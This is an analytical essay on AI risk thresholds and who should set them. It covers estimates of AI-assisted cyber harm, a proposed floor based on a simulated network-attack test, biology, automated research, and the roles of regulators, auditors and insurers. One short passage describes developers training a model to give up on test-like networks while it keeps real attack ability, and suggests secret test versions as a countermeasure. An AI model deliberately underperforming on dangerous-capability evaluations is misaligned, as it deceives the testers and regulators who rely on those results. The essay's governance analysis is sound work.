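*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold might be the ability to write working attacks on hospital software. A risk threshold might prohibit a release that raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A model with that ability could exceed the risk threshold if anyone can use it but stay below it if only a few vetted security teams can.

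Risk thresholds directly address the harm that matters to society and put different dangers on one scale. Without them, a developer might unknowingly tolerate a far higher chance of 1,000 deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to estimate a risk and then decide that this amount is acceptable.

The main drawback is the lack of reliable risk estimates, partly because the relevant information is split. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers and weak targets. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend three steps:

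1. The company states how much risk is acceptable.
2. It works out how a model could cause harm, and which abilities would push the risk above that level. These abilities become its capability thresholds.
3. It relies mainly on the capability thresholds when it decides whether to train or release a model.

The risk estimates inform these decisions but do not determine them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers usually skip the first step and rely on capability thresholds alone.

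Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds but call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them. Setting a threshold requires deciding how much to value a human life and how to weigh scientific progress against possible deaths, and a company has no special authority to decide this for everyone else.

A regulator could not simply copy a threshold from another industry, because existing thresholds vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Somebody would also have to decide which harms to count together under one limit. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and now have one limit of 100 in a million for all three. If an AI developer had a limit of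 1 in 10,000 for each "scenario", it could divide cyberattacks into ten scenarios and accept a total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

### What experts said about who should decide

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative. They invited 379 people, mostly from a network that advises the OECD, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

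| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The participants clearly rejected the current arrangement, in which companies mostly choose the thresholds. They were very concerned about conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies playing down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). Their support for panels is harder to act on, because it is easy to agree that everyone should be involved, and the statement did not specify who decides when panel members disagree.

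The experts supported capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and "red lines" (1.01), which are abilities that no safeguard would make acceptable. They only weakly supported thresholds based on training compute (0.28). They had no collective view on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00), which fits the advice of Koessler and colleagues. Schuett helped write both publications, so they are not fully independent.

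Schuett and colleagues urge caution in interpreting the results. Nearly half of the participants who gave a location were in the United States or Britain, only about a fifth worked in the private sector, and the survey included no question about whether thresholds are a good idea.

### Calculating the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to turn this approach into common floors. For each route an attacker could take, it calculates:

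expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

It adds up the harm expected from each route, subtracts the harm expected without AI, and multiplies the result by a factor for how openly the developer releases the model. The factor is close to zero if only the developer's staff can use the model, 1 if anyone can use it through the developer's servers, and 2 if anyone can download it.

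One example is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It then assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, leads to another 5,000 attempts, 60% of which succeed, adding $12 billion. The table shows the paper's ten routes in four groups.

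| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud, and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on hardened targets, suppliers, infrastructure and governments | $90 billion | $0.3 billion |
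| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The paper compares the $67.9 billion total with $1 billion, the amount of property damage that counts as a catastrophe in California. The comparison is only rough, because California's threshold applies to a single incident, while the total comes from a year of mostly small crimes. To bring the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to limit attackers to about 1.5% of the access they would have with a public release.

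### How far the cyber figures can move

Most of the inputs are the researchers' own illustrative estimates. The $500 billion comes from an outside study, which gives a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose figures for the ten routes that add up to $500 billion. The 60% comes from a test in a simulated network, and the factors for different kinds of release have no source. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

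| Change | Harm added by AI with a public release |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Harm without AI is $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Harm without AI is $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| Defenders' own AI prevents 75% of the added harm in the first two groups | $30.7 billion |
| Existing criminals also succeed more often | $164 billion |
| The model succeeds in 20% of simulated attacks instead of 60% | $55.9 billion |
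| The model never succeeds | $49.9 billion |

The paper's total includes only the extra attempts. The $164 billion figure is based on the assumption that already active criminals in the first three groups also reach the paper's success rates for AI-assisted attempts.

Every result is well above $1 billion, so the conclusion about public release holds under all these changes. The conclusion about restricted release is much weaker, because nobody has measured how much of the danger from gangs that attack large companies would remain if the developer checked who its customers are. The paper assumes that only 0.9% would remain and estimates $0.32 billion of added harm. If 5% remained, the total would be $1.05 billion.

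In the last row of the table, a model that fails every simulated attack still adds almost $50 billion in estimated harm, because most of the estimated harm comes from simple crimes. If $1 billion were really the limit, the threshold would have to be far below the ability to complete such an attack. The paper acknowledges that its proposed floor does not depend on the dollar figures.

### The proposed floor for cyberattacks

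The floor uses a test called TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A developer must strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The model may process 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The testing software and the number of attempts must be fixed in advance.

The argument for this floor is that it marks a visible change. No model released before 2026 completed the attack. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. A common floor would have applied to both models. Under the companies' own policies, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its High threshold and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so the stronger model triggered nothing.

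The paper's floor also has an open parameter, because the paper does not set the number of attempts. To avoid relying on one lucky result, it requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method it chooses, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts fail. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of triggering the floor in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A regulator would have to set the number of attempts, or developers would have a reason to run few tests.

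The floor also does not specify how strong the safeguards must be. The 1.5% figure could serve as a target, but the paper presents it only as an illustration. Checking whether a developer meets it would require data on how often banned customers get through, how often tricks defeat the model's refusals and how well the developer protects the model's weights. The paper concludes that outsiders could verify the test result now, but that nobody has the authority to enforce a common floor.

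### Why biology has no floor yet

The same formula does not yet produce a minimum threshold for biological weapons. Researchers can compare estimates of cyber harm with real data because criminals attack computers constantly, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to leave a useful record of how many people try, how often they succeed or how many people they would kill.

The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 5% chance at each of three practical stages. A model that makes the planning perfect only doubles the overall chance, from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 8,000, which is why high scores on knowledge tests are a poor measure of the total risk. But some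 stages offer several routes, and if a practical stage has three independent ones, each with a 5% chance, the chance of getting through it is about 14%.

Current tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. The paper found no test that is still difficult for the best models, has been checked by several organisations and covers the whole process, so it specifies only what a future floor should look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and the floor would apply if a cautious reading of their estimates showed, for example, that the model doubled the chance of success. Most of the extra help would have to come at the practical stages.

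### A speed limit for automated AI research

The paper takes a different approach to AI systems that speed up AI research, because nobody can list all the ways this might cause harm. It looks for a floor that already fits the three leading companies' policies. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate for a year, which gives one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months", which also gives one extra year if it means three months. The paper proposes OpenAI's version as the common floor, with progress measured by a composite score from many AI tests.

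Its example compares Claude Mythos Preview with a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. The score rose from 145 to 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

The example also shows the drawback of building a floor from what every company already accepts. A developer that kept up 2.7 times the normal rate for a year would gain far more than one extra year of progress and could cross Anthropic's threshold, but it would never cross the common floor. The floor also reacts slowly because it measures progress made before the newest model could help with research. However, outsiders can calculate it from published scores, while most of the evidence behind Anthropic's November determination is secret.

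### Seven possible threshold-setters

Ideally, whoever sets the thresholds would know a lot about the models, gain nothing from lenient thresholds, have the authority to decide for the public, act quickly and be able to check the results.

| Who sets the number | Information | Incentive | Legitimacy | Speed | Power to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Little technical knowledge | Voters, but also lobbying | Highest | Slow | Can give it to others |
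| Agency | Good if it can demand data | Public safety, but also politics | High if its rules are public | Medium | Strong |
| Standards body | Good, from its members | Depends on who takes part | Medium | Slow | None of its own |
| Industry group | Very good | Same as its members' | Low | Fast | Weak |
| Auditor | Good for its clients | Depends on who pays | Low | Fast | Strong with full access |
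| Insurer | Limited by the lack of past losses | Good, up to the most it must pay | Low | Fast | Can insist on inspections |
| Developer | Best for its own models | Bears only part of the harm | Lowest | Fastest | Full, but others cannot rely on it |

Developers have the best information for setting thresholds, but also the worst incentives. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that an honest estimate of the total risk would scare off investors and bring in regulators, so companies have good reason not to publish one. Developers also rarely seek a mandate from anyone else. For at least one company, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no evidence that it had asked the public or regulators what risk would be acceptable.

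An industry group can at least make companies' thresholds more alike. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that six members had independently written nearly the same rule, which applies when a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use biological weapons. The group also found that the members had not agreed on what "significantly" means, but it left each company to define the word. The members also compared the model's help with different baselines, such as the tools available in 2021, online resources from 2023 or whatever is public today. The last baseline changes as the technology does, which is also a weakness of Google's comparison with other public models.

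Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, proposes that standards bodies such as NIST define a common list of the simpler abilities that lead up to dangerous ones, and that the Frontier Model Forum secure an initial agreement among developers. This is a sensible use of a standards body, which can define a test well without deciding how many deaths are acceptable. NIST's experience with contractors suggests that it might leave that number unspecified.

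An agency can combine authority with access to secret information about both models and attackers, but it loses much of its legitimacy if it keeps its criteria secret, as the US government does. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that leading companies at least discussed the reviews with the White House in August 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller companies were unhappy about the secrecy. They cannot read the rules that their larger competitors helped shape.

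Companies sometimes keep the choice even when the government is involved. In September six large AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of the message as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of competing developers, predicts that the accord will not slow their race, because each company can still choose how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable.

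Auditors are better suited to checking whether a model exceeds a threshold than to setting the threshold. Accredited third parties were the most popular choice for this check in the Oxford survey (1.28). However, an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to fail a client.

Insurers would lose money if they underestimated a risk, so they have a better incentive than most other candidates to estimate it accurately. But this incentive applies only up to the policy limit. If an insurer covers at most $1 billion, it loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one.

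The comparison supports splitting the decision. A legislature, or an agency it has instructed, should decide how much harm is acceptable. A standards body can use developers' data to help answer the technical question of which test result corresponds to that level of harm. The North American power grid already uses a similar division, in which an industry-wide body writes the criteria and a federal agency has to approve them.

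### Three ways to share the choice

An agency could set a minimum threshold and let developers set stricter ones. For example, it could require safeguards once a model completes a simulated attack in one of 50 attempts, while a cautious developer could add them once its model completes half the steps. As with the floor for banks' internal models, the agency would only have to decide what is clearly too weak, which is easier than finding the best number for every company. This works best for cyberattacks, where a usable test exists.

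A default that developers can depart from is more flexible. The agency would name a test and a score, and a developer could use others if it published its reasons. This suits automated research, where experts still disagree about how to measure progress. As with the payment card rules, the default's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the agency could reject poor reasons. A departure could also expire after a year unless the developer justified it again.

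In the third design, the developer proposes a threshold and the agency must approve it before release. This draws on the developer's knowledge but leaves the final decision to the agency, and it can work where nobody can yet defend a common number, as in biology. This design needs the most staff, and an agency that reviews each company separately may approve quite different levels of risk. The agency should therefore publish its decisions as far as security allows.

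The Oxford survey offers only weak support for such arrangements. Participants rated a statement about governments and companies setting thresholds together, for example with governments fixing the outer limits and companies choosing their own thresholds within them. The average rating was almost exactly neutral. Some participants may have objected to the absence of academics and civil society rather than to a common minimum.

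### Objections to common thresholds

Common minimum thresholds may be premature, because a floor based on poor estimates could block useful models or give false reassurance. The cyber example shows how large the errors could be. But a developer that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written the number down. Collman and colleagues argue for publishing even a guess, so that others can criticise it and the developer can update it. The consequences of crossing a threshold can also depend on the quality of the evidence behind it. A rough threshold is good enough to require more testing or a report to a regulator, even if it is too uncertain to ban a release.

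Tests go out of date as models improve. The best models already scored about 93% on one of the cyber tests that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* considered, so the test no longer distinguished between them. The TLO floor may soon have the same problem. The paper suggests adding higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened targets without human help. A law could name the dangerous ability and let an agency replace the test. Running the old and new tests on the same models would show whether the replacement had weakened the threshold.

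Rules on which models to cover can also adjust automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the most advanced AI by comparison with the best current systems rather than by training compute. This keeps the definition up to date but can miss a specialised model that is dangerous in only one field.

**Developers may tune their models to the test.** Companies want high scores on most AI tests but may prefer low ones on tests of dangerous abilities. A developer could train a model to give up in networks that look like TLO while it remains able to attack real ones. Testers can counter this by keeping some versions of the test secret and examining the model before the developer trains it to refuse. The measure for automated research is partly protected, because a company that lowers its scores to stay below the floor also makes its product look worse.

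Even when testers are honest, their results depend on the token limit. Models did up to 59% better in simulated attacks when testers raised it from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

**A common minimum may lead careful developers to relax their own limits.** Whether this would increase the total expected harm depends on how much the companies' limits differ. Suppose three companies accept expected harms of 2, 5 and 50, and a new rule allows at most 10. Even if all three move to 10, the total falls from 57 to 30. If the third company had accepted only 15, the total would rise from 22 to 30. A common minimum is therefore most useful when at least one company is much more careless than the rest. A law can make companies less likely to relax their limits by also holding them to their own stricter promises, as California does, though it would have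 to make those promises harder to withdraw.

**Some developers will be outside the system.** The Star reports that President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). A national minimum threshold can apply to foreign companies that sell their models in the country, but it cannot stop people from downloading a model released abroad.

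Partial coverage can still be worthwhile. If developers outside the system cause 30% of the expected harm, and a floor halves the harm from the rest, total harm falls by 35%. This benefit would disappear only if the harm from outside developers more than doubled, for example because users switched to their models. Criminals, who will look for the least protected model, are more likely to switch than ordinary customers. A regulator could watch for this by running the same tests on foreign models that anyone can download.
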